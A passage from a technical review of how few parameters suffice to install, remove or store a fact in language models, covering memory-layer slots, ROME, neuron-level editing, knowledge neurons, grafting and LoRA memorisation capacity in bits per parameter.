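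Chance is unlikely to explain core sets of this size. If texts each read 2,000 slots at random out of about a million, two texts would share about 4 slots on average, and three would share less than 0.01. Models read some slots much more than others, which makes chance overlap more likely. In one of the million-slot memories of Lample and colleagues, the test text used only 26% of the slots. But even if all reads fell on a quarter of the table, two texts would share only about 15 slots by chance, and three would share about 0.1. The 169 slots therefore reflect something that the texts have in common, though the calculation doesn't show whether that is the cat, the title of the show, or the full stop at the end.

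### Slots and entity boundaries

Lin and colleagues coloured each token in a sentence by how many core slots it involves, to see where the model reads these slots, and then did the same for the top 100 slots in the TF-IDF ranking. The two colourings generally matched. Tokens that involved more slots often lay at the boundaries of entities, where a name such as "Walter Hagen" begins or ends. The researchers suggest that the important reads and writes may happen there, and that the ranking finds the slots that matter for a fact without needing the question.

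This qualitative finding comes from looking at coloured text, with no count of how many of the 100 trainable slots are also core slots. In her post on the *continual learning problem*, Lin calls the analysis "very basic" and adds that the trainable slots also align with tokens of high information content. She says much more thorough work is possible, like the research on locating and editing facts in ordinary models.

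We would expect this kind of match even if the model stored the answer somewhere else, because both methods pick out slots near names. The core set favours words that every paraphrase repeats, which are mostly names. TF-IDF favours names too, because a little-known swimmer's name appears often in the batch and rarely in web text. The evidence that the trained slots matter is that the model answers correctly after training them, and this doesn't depend on the colours.

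A stronger test would train 25 slots that the model reads at the names and, in a separate run, 25 slots that it reads only at other words. If training adds the fact at the names, the second run should fail much more often.

### Why a few slots can be enough

The overlap formula from the training experiment explains how 25 slots can do the work when the texts share hundreds. For one head, a training token $x$ and a token $q$ of the question, one gradient step changes the lookup result for $q$ by

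$$\Delta y(q) = -\eta\, g(x) \sum_{i \in T} s_i(x)\, s_i(q)$$

where $g(x)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the lookup result at $x$. Only trained slots that both tokens read contribute to the sum.

Each slot's contribution is a product of two weights, so slots that get little weight from both tokens contribute little, although the core set counts them like any others. Because $g(x)$ is outside the sum, the choice of slots affects how far $y(q)$ moves but not the direction. Training four slots therefore moves $y(q)$ in the same direction as training all 32, but less far, and a higher learning rate can make up the difference.

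Here is an illustration with invented weights. Of the 32 slots that one head reads, let 4 have a weight of 0.15 each and let the other 28 share the remaining 0.4 equally, with the same weights for $x$ and $q$. The sum is then

$$4 \times 0.15^2 + 28 \times \left(\frac{0.4}{28}\right)^2 \approx 0.0900 + 0.0057 = 0.0957$$

The four heavy slots account for 94% of the change. Training only those four and raising the learning rate by about 6% has the same effect on this token as training all 32.

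The result depends on the weights being uneven. If all 32 slots had a weight of 1/32, four of them would account for only 12.5% of the change, and it would take 31 to get above 94%. The example also assumes that both tokens put their weight on the same slots. If the slots with large weights for the training token have small weights for the question token, the products of the two weights are small, and training needs more slots or a higher learning rate.

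The smallest sufficient $t$ therefore depends on the learning rate. Staying with the invented weights, suppose the model gives the right answer as soon as $\eta$ times the sum reaches 0.1, and that training takes the heaviest slots first:

| Learning rate | Fewest slots that are enough after one step |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | all 32 fall short |
| 1.05 | 30 |
| 1.1 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

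The fact, the model and the text are the same in every row, but the number of slots the fact needs drops from 30 to 4 when the learning rate rises by 14%. Taking more steps has roughly the same effect as raising the rate, as long as the slope doesn't change much between steps. The two learning rates in the published sweep, 0.1 and 2, differ by a factor of 20. The published counts for the three facts don't come with a learning rate, so we can't tell where they belong in such a table.

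A real batch has many training tokens, and their contributions add up:

$$\Delta y(q) = -\eta \sum_x g(x) \sum_{i \in T} s_i(x)\, s_i(q)$$

(If the loss is an average over tokens, the whole expression is divided by their number. With four heads, the inner sum also runs over pairs of heads.)

The choice of slots affects the direction because different slots give different training tokens more influence. A slot that the model reads at nearly every word collects slopes from across the batch, most of which concern predicting words like "appeared" or "beloved", while a slot read mainly at *Rising Damp* collects slopes from fewer places. Apart from the forgetting, this may partly explain why ranking by raw counts led to less learning than TF-IDF at $t = 50$.

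The gradients that help most with the question probably come from statements that give the title before the name. In "Rising Damp features a notable feline character named Vienna", attention above the memory layer links "Vienna" back to "Damp". The loss on "Vienna" therefore has a gradient at "Damp" too, so training can store something useful in the slots that the model reads there. The question also contains "Damp", so the model can retrieve this information before it answers.

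The golf statements might be less helpful than the cat statements. Only one of the three printed golf statements ends with Hagen's name, and another, "Walter Hagen's British Open win was a historic moment for US golfers", leaves out that he was the first US-born winner. This could be why the fact needed 100 slots, although the model may also have had many other golfers' names to choose from.

The formula covers only the lookup result $y(q)$, not the gate or the ten layers above it. A large change in $y(q)$ could have little effect on the answer if the gate scales the changed entries to near zero.

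Training as few slots as possible has a cost as well. Suppose $y(q)$ has to move by some vector $\delta$. The smallest set of changes that achieves this, measured by total squared length, is

$$\Delta V_i = \frac{s_i(q)}{\sum_{j \in T} s_j(q)^2}\;\delta$$

Training all four heavy slots from the example moves each value vector by $0.15/0.09 \approx 1.7$ times $\delta$. Training only one of them moves its vector by $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$ times $\delta$, so an unrelated text that reads only that slot is disturbed four times as much. But fewer unrelated texts will read a changed slot when only one has changed. Which effect matters more for forgetting depends on how the other texts' reads are distributed, so training the fewest slots that can teach a fact doesn't necessarily cause the least forgetting.

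### Limits of the smallest sufficient $t$

Because the sweep starts at 25, the true minimum for the swimmer and the cat could be anything from 1 to 25, so the swimmer's ratio could be anything from 0.2% to 5%. For the golfer, if the researchers used the same steps as in the main sweep and a larger budget never does worse than a smaller one, 50 slots failed and 100 succeeded, so the minimum is between 51 and 100, or 26% to 52% of the core set. Nothing in the paper narrows these ranges, and rerunning the experiment with $t$ = 1, 2, 5 and 10 would take little compute.

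The search also follows a single ranking. It tests the top 25 slots, then the top 50, and so on, so it never tests a set that skips a higher-ranked slot. There are about $10^{41}$ ways to choose 25 slots from the swimmer's core set alone, which is too many to try. The ranking is probably not the best one, because TF-IDF counts how often the model reads a slot but ignores the weights, which matter according to the overlap formula. A slot that the model reads in every sentence with a weight of 0.01 can outrank one that it reads half as often with a weight of 0.2.

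The paper partly answers this objection. Its comparison with raw counts shows that the ranking matters at small budgets, at least on average over the thousand facts. It doesn't show how far TF-IDF is from the best choice, and Lin and colleagues suggest trying other ranking criteria and letting $t$ vary with the input.

A researcher could get a tighter bound by training 100 slots, then resetting them to their old values one at a time, starting with those that changed least, until resetting another would make the answer wrong. The slots still changed would be enough for the answer, and there might be far fewer than 100 of them. Their number would still be only an upper bound, since resetting the slots in another order could leave a smaller set.

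A second weakness of the ratios is that the core set can only shrink as paraphrases are added. If each of 2,000 slots read for the question had a 99% chance of being read for any given paraphrase, independently of the others, about 1,050 would survive 64 paraphrases. With a 90% chance, only about 2 would. Real slots aren't independent, but the calculation shows how sensitive the count is. A single paraphrase that leaves out a name could remove dozens of slots. If another batch of paraphrases had cut the cat's core set from 169 to 100, the ratio would have risen from 15% to 25% with no change in what the model had to learn. Counting the slots read for at least 90% of the paraphrases would be steadier.

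Some core slots probably serve common words and punctuation. The definition doesn't discount slots that the model also reads on unrelated text, so a slot that helps predict what follows "was" counts as core if the model reads it for every paraphrase and for the question.

A start-of-text marker could add many more slots to every core set. Some models put the same marker at the beginning of every text. A token can only draw on what comes before it, so the vector at that position is always the same, and the model would read the same slots there each time, up to 128 of them. The published examples show an end marker and no start marker, so this may not have happened. If it did, three quarters of the cat's 169 slots could come from the marker, which is unrelated to the cat.

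The paper doesn't separate general-purpose slots from the rest of the core set, although the background counts it already uses for the ranking would make this easy. Another simple control would be to intersect the question's accessed set with those of 64 unrelated sentences. Any slots in the intersection could not be specific to the fact. If 100 of the cat's 169 slots were general, the 25 trained slots would equal more than a third of the remaining 69.

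Prior knowledge complicates the average over the thousand facts and could also affect these three. The published counts don't show how the model answered beforehand, and if it was nearly right, a small change would be enough. "4 years" is a plausible guess for the length of a sporting ban, and a model with no knowledge of the swimmer might still give it a fair probability. "Vienna" is a much less likely guess for the name of a cat, so the cat is the more convincing of the two examples with $t = 25$. Hagen, probably the best known of the three answers, needed the most slots, so prior knowledge can't fully explain the differences.

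The slot is also a somewhat arbitrary unit of counting. Berges and colleagues varied the length of the value vectors while keeping the total size of the table fixed. In a model with 373 million parameters besides the memory, a million vectors of length 1,024 gave a loss of 8.34 on TriviaQA answers, compared with 8.49 for four million vectors of length 256 and 8.53 for half a million of length 2,048. These designs perform almost equally well, but 25,600 trainable numbers would fill 25, 100 and 12.5 slots respectively. Comparisons with other architectures therefore have to count trainable numbers rather than slots, and how much information those numbers hold has to be measured separately.

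Finally, three examples are too few to show how the counts vary across facts. The paper's statement about "most questions" implies that the researchers looked at more, but it gives no histogram or average. All three facts needed 100 slots or fewer. If they were a random sample, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 37% of facts do (since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). Examples in a paper are usually chosen to illustrate a point, so these probably support even less than this. For the thousand facts in the experiment, the smallest sufficient $t$ could be 25 for nearly all of them, or a long tail of facts could need several hundred slots or never be learned at any budget.

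## Interventions on ordinary transformers: how few neurons or weights are enough

Few language models have a memory table, so the slot counts would matter little if ordinary feed-forward layers worked very differently. An ordinary layer has neurons instead of slots, and each neuron is a key paired with a value vector. For years before the Meta experiment, researchers had been changing, deleting and transplanting small groups of neurons and weights, usually to correct outdated facts or to store fine-tuned models in less space. Their papers report many counts, but these measure different things.

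### Sufficient and necessary sets

To install a fact, researchers change a few parameters in a model that gives some other answer, then check whether the new answer appears. The Meta experiment does this with slots. To remove a fact, they start with a model that answers correctly and set parameters to zero until it no longer does. In grafting, they copy only a few of the changed values from a fully fine-tuned model back into the original.

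Installing and grafting test whether a set of parameters is sufficient, while removing tests whether it is necessary. These tests can give very different numbers. Suppose a model can reach an answer by three separate routes, each of which needs all ten of its neurons. Ten neurons are sufficient, because one intact route produces the answer, and erasing the answer takes three deletions, one from each route. If the model had only one route, ten neurons would still be sufficient, but deleting any one of them would erase the answer. Redundancy therefore raises the number of deletions needed without changing how many neurons are sufficient, and neither number equals the thirty neurons that take part in the first model.

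### ROME: one edit, three counts

The best-known method for installing a fact is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first used a method called causal tracing to find where the model recalls a fact. They gave the model a prompt about a subject, added noise to the vectors for the subject's name so that the model no longer answered correctly, and then restored the original output of one part of the network at a time. If the right answer came back, that part mattered for recall. According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), they found that recall depends disproportionately on a few feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

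ROME edits one such layer. Write $k$ for the vector of all the layer's coefficients at a token, and $W$ for the matrix whose columns are the value vectors, so that the layer's output is $Wk$. Let $k_*$ be the coefficients at the last token of the subject's name. Gradient descent finds an output $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer, and ROME then changes $W$ so that $k_*$ produces exactly $v_*$. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) gives the change as

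$$\Delta W = \frac{r\, k_*^{\top} C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad r = v_* - W k_*$$

where $C$ describes how the coefficients vary together over ordinary text. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $k_*$ gives $r$, as it should. For any other token, with coefficients $k$, the output moves by

$$\Delta W\, k = r \cdot \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction measures how much the two tokens overlap, so it has the same role as the sum of products of weights in a memory layer. $C^{-1}$ reduces the influence of patterns common in ordinary text, which is roughly what the TF-IDF ranking does for slots.

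In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, $W$ has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, so Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) count 67 million changed weights for one ROME edit in *Precise Localization of Memories*. But ROME adds different multiples of the same vector, $r$, to all 16,384 value vectors. Two vectors, one with 4,096 entries and one with 16,384, therefore describe the whole change in 20,480 numbers. ROME computes the longer vector from the subject's name and the statistics of ordinary text, without using the new answer. Training on the new answer sets only the 4,096 entries of $v_*$.

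The same edit therefore changes 67 million weights, but the change can be described with 20,480 numbers, and only 4,096 numbers are trained. The Meta figure of 25,600 is a count of weights that may change. ROME looks about 2,600 times as large as that if we count the weights it changes, and about one-sixth as large if we count only the numbers that are trained.

*ALOE* (2026) describes an edit as solving two problems: what to write, and which internal states should receive it (the address). In ROME, $r$ is what the edit writes and $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}$ is the address. In a memory layer, the frozen keys supply the addresses, and training changes only what the slots contain. Small counts are possible in both cases because the model already has distinct internal states for different subjects. A model without a distinctive internal state for *Rising Damp* would need more training. None of the counts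 include the millions of frozen parameters that produce that state.

### Editing about twenty neurons

Pan and colleagues wanted a more precise edit than ROME's, because they found that ROME relies heavily on the subject and neglects the relation. After they used it to make the actress Jean Smart a cello teacher, Llama 2 also placed her birth in the Czech Republic. Their own method, FiNE, changes the value vectors of a few neurons and leaves the rest of the model frozen. It chooses the neurons by their contribution to the old answer. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and an answer token $t$, the contribution is

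$$c_{i,l,t} = q_i^l \,\big(W_u W_{\text{out}}^l\big)_{t,i}$$

Here $q_i^l$ is the neuron's coefficient at the last token of the prompt, $W_{\text{out}}^l$ holds the layer's value vectors, and $W_u$ is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into scores for words. A neuron scores highly if it is active and its value vector raises the old answer's score. For an edit that replaced "India" as someone's country of citizenship, the top three neurons in GPT-J raised the scores of words such as "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "Gujarat".

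FiNE selects the top five neurons for each token of the old answer, excluding the last three layers, or about 20 neurons per fact. It trains a change to each neuron's value vector for at most 50 steps. On a set of counterfactual edits, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% to 100% of the time, about the same as with ROME. The edited Llama 2 still said Jean Smart was born in Seattle.

In Llama 2, the average edit changes 97,000 numbers. (The text of the paper gives around $10^4$, but 20 neurons with 4,096 numbers each already make 82,000.) Pan and colleagues also varied the number of neurons per answer token from 1 to 20. With more neurons, the model generally did better on questions whose answers followed from the edit, but its answers about other facts changed slightly more. They don't report the smallest number of neurons that is enough for each fact, so there is no figure to compare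 with the 25 slots for the cat.

The method also needs an old answer to start from. It replaces "India" with another country, for example, which is a different problem from teaching a model the name of a cat it has never come across.

### One added neuron

An even smaller set can be enough. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, added one neuron to a feed-forward layer, froze everything else, and trained the neuron until the model gave the required answer. They describe its weights as two vectors with thousands of entries each. In GPT-J, each vector would have 4,096 entries, for a total of 8,192 trainable weights, about a third as many as for the cat.

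The researchers suspected that one neuron might not have room for longer answers, so they tested 100 items that each required an answer of about 100 tokens. Training a single neuron per item gave an accuracy of 98.6% on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and 100% on GPT-J and Llama 3. Accuracy was judged by meaning rather than exact wording, on the same items used for training. The researchers explain that the neuron pushes the model's internal state in a direction from which the existing layers produce the rest, rather than storing the text from scratch.

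With one neuron per fact, something must still determine when that neuron is used. In the full system, a separate network first decides whether a query concerns an edited fact. If it does, another network generates the neuron's weights for that query. Otherwise the weights are zero. So unlike a trained memory slot, the neuron doesn't have to distinguish its fact from unrelated text. The figure of 8,192 covers what the system writes for one fact, but excludes the network that decides when to write it.

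These are the counts for installing one fact:

| Method | Model | Numbers changed or added | Numbers that training chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory slots (the cat) | 1.3 billion parameters plus memory | 25,600 | 25,600 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 67 million | 4,096 |
| About 20 neurons (Pan and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | 97,000 | 97,000 |
| One added neuron (Wan and colleagues) | GPT-J | 8,192 | 8,192 |

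Small sufficient sets also exist outside memory layers. The largest value in the last column is about 24 times the smallest, but the facts, models and tests all differ. Each method also fixes the size of its update in advance, so none of these numbers is a minimum.

### What happens to the old answer

Recent work suggests that ROME does not overwrite a fact where the model stores it, so the size of the edit may not indicate the size of the fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for weights in the edited matrix that would bring the old answer back when set to zero. They trained one mask, which selects the weights to zero, on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. They used ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads edits over several layers and can insert thousands at once.

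In GPT-2 XL, using a mask to zero 10% of the edited matrix made the model prefer the old answer again for 82% of unseen ROME edits. Across three models and both editing methods, such masks removed 4.5% to 15.3% of one layer's weights and reversed 68% to 82% of unseen edits. Each mask was the same for every edit, so it could not have contained the old answer for each new subject. Those answers must still have been somewhere in the model, suppressed by the edits.

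Holmov and colleagues trace the suppression to attention. In GPT-2 XL, the ROME edit increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35-fold, and later attention layers responded strongly to this signal. The later feed-forward layers behaved much as they had before the edit. When the mask was in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) finds broadly the same pattern for four editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning. Middle and later attention layers supply most of the new answer's gain. The paper differs in finding that feed-forward layers also help suppress the old answer.

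A reversal in these tests means only that the old answer became more probable than the new one. The recovery was incomplete, since the model's first choice matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of the unseen cases. Even so, the result makes the size of an edit a doubtful measure of the size of a stored fact. An edit has to make the new answer more probable than the old one, so it may need to be larger just because the old answer was very probable. Similarly, if the model already gave a wrong name for the cat a high probability, some of the 25 memory slots may have served to make that name less probable.

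The masks are also large. The edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million weights, so 10% is about a million, far more than any of the trained parameter counts in the table above.

### Removing a fact

The idea that a few neurons hold a fact owes much to *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), by Dai, Dong and colleagues. They worked with BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, and scored each neuron by how much it raised the probability of the correct word. If $a_i$ is the neuron's normal coefficient and $P$ the probability of the correct word, the score is

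$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

They raised the coefficient from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the answer along the way. They repeated this for several differently worded prompts about the same fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. The resulting set resembles the core set of a memory layer, but with a looser rule about how many wordings must share a neuron.

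*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* reports an average of about four knowledge neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000 in BERT-base. This number is partly a product of the method, because the researchers adjusted the share of prompts that had to identify the same neuron until the average for each type of fact was between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average. A fall of that size, such as from 0.50 to about 0.36, would often leave the correct answer in first place. The neurons contribute to the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the model needs them.

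Later findings count against this idea. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) cites findings that different queries about one fact may activate different knowledge neurons. Pan and colleagues also tried editing facts through knowledge neurons, and the edited models scored between 17% and 21% for giving the new answer, below the 22% to 27% that the same models scored before editing. But this method adds fixed vectors to the weights instead of training them, so the failure may be due to the size or direction of the change, and it doesn't show that training the same neurons would fail.

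*Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2024), by Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, trained a mask to choose which weights to remove from GPT-2. The training aimed to remove as few weights as possible while making the model lose a chosen set of facts, keep other facts, and still predict ordinary text well. The resulting subnetworks contained less than 2% of the weights the mask could have removed, and deleting them suppressed the chosen facts but preserved most of the model's other abilities.

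Less than 2% of the weights can still be a large number. The smallest GPT-2 has about 85 million weights in its layers, and 1% of those would be 850,000. The subnetworks also cover collections of facts, and many weights could serve several facts at once, so dividing a subnetwork's size by its number of facts wouldn't give the number of weights per fact. Holmov and colleagues point out that the subnetworks span several layers, which makes it puzzling that an edit to one layer can change the answer, though suppression would explain it.

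Maini, Mozer and colleagues found a much smaller necessary set in image classifiers (*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, 2023). They studied networks that had learned training images with deliberately wrong labels. Nothing in such an image supports its label, so a network that gives that label has memorised the example. For each image, they set neurons to zero one at a time until the network's answer changed, choosing neurons whose removal most reduced performance on that image while doing little damage to others. This often took only about five neurons or channels (groups of units that share weights) for memorised examples, and generally more for ordinary ones.

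This fits the idea of separate routes. A typical image of a cat has many features that point to "cat", so deleting a few leaves others intact, while a wrong label may depend on a single route. The name Vienna is arbitrary in much the way a wrong label is, so we might expect a new fact to be just as fragile. Nobody has tested this by deleting trained slots one by one. The comparison is also loose, because an image network with ten possible labels flips more easily to another answer than a language model with tens of thousands of tokens.

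Maini and colleagues also showed that training can determine where a network memorises examples. They reserved certain neurons for individual examples during training, and switching those neurons off afterwards reduced accuracy on memorised examples from 100% to 3%. So memorised information can end up in a small part of a network because of how the network was trained, as may have happened in the Meta experiment, which allowed only a few slots to change.

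### Grafting a few of the changes

Training with a small budget forces a model to find a solution that fits the budget. Grafting tests something slightly different: whether a solution that used all the parameters already contains a small part that works alone. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the fine-tuned one, the grafted model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + m \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0)$$

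where $m$ is 1 for the few parameters that keep their new values and 0 for all others.

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) trained a mask $m$ to select which fine-tuned values to copy into the pretrained model so that the resulting grafted model did well on the task. Copying about 0.01% of the parameters, with no further training of their values, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. In RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, this is about 12,500 parameters.

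The figure is for whole tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, so it sets neither an upper nor a lower limit for a single fact. A task covers far more examples than a fact does, but the model may already have most of the ability the task needs, as with training only RoBERTa's bias vectors.

The count of 12,500 values also omits their positions, which training chose too. There are about $2^{184{,}000}$ ways to pick 12,500 parameters from 125 million, so specifying one choice takes about 184,000 bits, or 15 per parameter. That is close to the 16 bits that many models use to store a parameter's value. Specifying 25 slots from a million takes only about 415 bits in total, which is negligible beside 25,600 values.

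In an older experiment, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020, *How fine can fine-tuning be?*) adapted BERT to language tasks with a mask that set some of its weights to zero and left the others at their original values. Only a small output layer for each task got new values. They could zero anywhere between 1% and 40% of the weights with little loss of performance, and were surprised by how many good masks they found.

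A random subset of the changes from fine-tuning also works, if it is larger. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Yu and colleagues, who discarded up to 99% of the changes at random with little effect on performance. The remaining 1% is a hundred times Panigrahi and colleagues' 0.01%. The models and tasks differ, so this factor is only a rough guide to how much careful selection helps.

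### Whether a small set locates the fact

If many different sets are sufficient, finding one of them doesn't tell us where the fact is. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem. It used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer contributed to recalling a fact, and then edited the same fact at different layers. The tracing results barely predicted where editing would work, and the choice of layer was a far better predictor. Tracing was of some use in only one of the several variants of the editing problem that the paper tested.

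Pan and colleagues got a compatible result when they ran ROME without its localisation step. The rate of successful edits fell only from about 99% to about 96%. The edits did less damage to other facts about the same subject, but the models' text became more repetitive. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) notes that ROME assumes any one of the layers picked out by tracing can hold the new fact. If that is right, the choice among those layers can't identify a single place where the fact is stored.

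The same holds for neurons. When Pan and colleagues restricted their method to a single layer of Llama 2, layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 each gave a success rate of at least 99%. These five sets have no neurons in common. The researchers then replaced the selected neurons with random ones, which is the control missing from the Meta experiment:

| Model | New answer, selected neurons | New answer, random neurons | Subject under another name, selected | Subject under another name, random |
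|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 85.6% | 90.6% | 60.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.9% | 98.9% | 89.8% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89.6% | 79.0% |

In Llama 3, about twenty neurons picked at random from hundreds of thousands worked as well as the selected ones on the edited prompt itself.

A short calculation makes this less surprising. For a small gradient step on a set $T$ of parameters, the loss changes by about

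$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_{j \in T} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2$$

Training any parameter with a nonzero slope can reduce the loss. At the same learning rate, training a random 1% of the parameters produces, on average, 1% of the improvement from training all of them. A learning rate 100 times as high can make up the difference if the steps stay small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Choosing the parameters with the steepest slopes allows a smaller set or a lower learning rate, but other choices usually reduce the loss too.

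Rios and colleagues tested random selection on a larger scale with a method called SpaRTA, which picks individual weights at random before training and trains only those and a small output layer for the task. On a set of film reviews, training the output layer alone gave accuracies between 92.7% and 95.8% across four models. Training 0.05% of the weights gave 96.2% to 97.4%, within 0.3 points of LoRA with a similar number of parameters, but the high baseline makes this weaker evidence for random selection. The methods differed more on a harder task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A Gemma model with about two billion parameters scored 18.0 with only the output layer trained, 56.5 when a random 0.037% of the weights were trained as well, 59.9 with LoRA and 63.6 with full fine-tuning.

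Rios and colleagues conclude that the number of trainable parameters matters more than how a method arranges them. They tested only classification tasks, so this is still a conjecture for facts. Pan and colleagues' work with random neurons comes closest to testing it on single facts.

If 25 slots are enough to teach the model the cat's name, they are enough even if a thousand other sets of 25 would have worked as well. The objection therefore doesn't affect the upper bound on the number of parameters needed. It applies only to the further claim that the fact "is in" those slots.

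The location of the neurons also affects answers to prompts other than the edited one. When the question used another name for the subject, the selected neurons in the table did 11 to 30 points better than random ones. So editing random neurons can produce the required words, but editing the selected ones seems to connect those words to the subject more reliably.

Hase and colleagues' result means that we can't infer where a model originally stored a fact from which parameters were edited to change it. It doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong about where models recall facts. If edits work by suppressing an old answer, a good place to suppress it may not be where the model stores it.

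Memory layers are also more restrictive than ordinary layers. An ordinary layer can have so many neurons active at once that several out of twenty random ones would usually be active on the question. For a 12-token question, the Meta model reads at most 1,536 of about a million slots. Twenty-five slots drawn at random from the whole table would include 0.04 of these on average, so about 96% of such draws would include none of them. It is still unknown whether it matters which of the slots read for the question are trained. One could test this by teaching the model the cat's name with 25 slots, starting again from the original model with those 25 frozen, and seeing how many times another 25 can take their place.

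## Capacity measurements: how many bits each trainable parameter stores

Counts of slots, neurons or weights measure the size of a change to a model but not how much information it holds. The same 25,600 numbers could store one cat's name or a long list of names. Researchers measure information in bits. Picking out one of $n$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so the result of a coin toss carries 1 bit and a card drawn from a 52-card pack carries about 5.7.

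### Memorised bits

A language model gives every text $x$ a probability $p(x)$, and a compression program can use these probabilities to encode the text in about $\ell(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Training the model on a text raises the text's probability and so shortens its code. For ordinary sentences, the number of bits saved is a poor measure of memorisation, because a model can also shorten their codes by getting better at English.

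Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed the ambiguity with random text. They picked every token independently, with equal chances, from a fixed list. Such text has no grammar and no topics, and one sequence gives no clue to another, so a model can beat chance on a sequence only by having stored something about it. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the method to LoRA. If $Q(x)$ is the probability of the sequence under the random process that produced it, the memorised bits are

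$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; -\log_2 Q(x) - \ell(x)\big)$$

Both groups used sequences of 64 tokens from a list of 2,048. Since $2{,}048 = 2^{11}$, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 204 bits, it has memorised the other 500. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that the model had never seen, and found fewer than 0.25 memorised bits in each.

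No model can save all of the 704 bits. Even a model that has stored $n$ sequences perfectly can't predict which one comes next, so it needs about $\log_2 n$ bits for the opening tokens. Those tokens identify the sequence, and the model can then predict the rest. With 800 sequences, the most a model can save is 694 bits, or 98.6%. One of the adapters reached 98% on 800 sequences, so it had stored them almost completely.

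The researchers train on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total number of bits stored stops rising. The largest total is the capacity, and dividing it by the number of trainable parameters gives the bits per trainable parameter. A LoRA adapter with 197,000 parameters stored 620,000 bits from 2,048 sequences, the same from 4,096, and 653,000 from 8,192, although the last set contained 5.8 million bits.

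These readings are lower bounds. They rose by 2% to 7% when Tan and colleagues doubled the training run from 128,000 to 256,000 steps. The formula also leaves out some learning. A pretrained model has learned to predict ordinary text, so it starts out worse than chance on random tokens. The small model in the main experiments initially needed 1,165 bits for a 704-bit sequence, and the formula gives zero until training removes the extra 461 bits. Several runs with very large sets therefore had a reading of zero, even though the adapter had clearly learned something about random tokens in general.

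### What LoRA adapters store

Tan and colleagues ran their longest experiments on a model with 2.2 million parameters, which they had first trained on Wikipedia text. After 256,000 steps they measured the following values:

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
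| LoRA on feed-forward layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.19 |

The feed-forward and attention adapters are nearly the same size, but the feed-forward adapter stores about 50% more. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because a feed-forward adapter changes the vector at the current position directly, while an attention adapter has to act through averages over earlier positions. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the feed-forward adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter 0.53. But the attention adapter stored nothing on that model at a higher learning rate, so better tuning might close part of the gap.

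Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a series of vectors that are fed to the model before the text. Its low capacity figure comes from a single run on 64 sequences. Those sequences contained 1.24 bits for every trainable parameter, so a shortage of data does not explain the low figure. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that a suitable prompt can make a transformer reproduce a great deal of data, so evidently gradient descent can fail to find a good prompt even when one exists.

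Rank-1 LoRA on two larger pretrained models stored about as many bits per trainable parameter as it did on the small model. Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 2.53 bits after 64,000 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 2.00 after 16,000, and both values were still rising. Three models from the older Pythia family reached only 0.73 to 1.32.

The frozen model underneath also limits what an adapter can store, though not in the way one might expect. Tan and colleagues attached the same rank-16 adapter to a model with random weights that had never learned anything. It stored 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the Wikipedia model under the same conditions. This looks as if adapters need the knowledge in a pretrained model, but the cause was much simpler. The random model's output layer could give a token a score of at most about 3.8 while the other 2,047 tokens stayed near zero. The softmax turns this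 into a probability of

$$\frac{e^{3.8}}{e^{3.8} + 2{,}047} \approx 0.021$$

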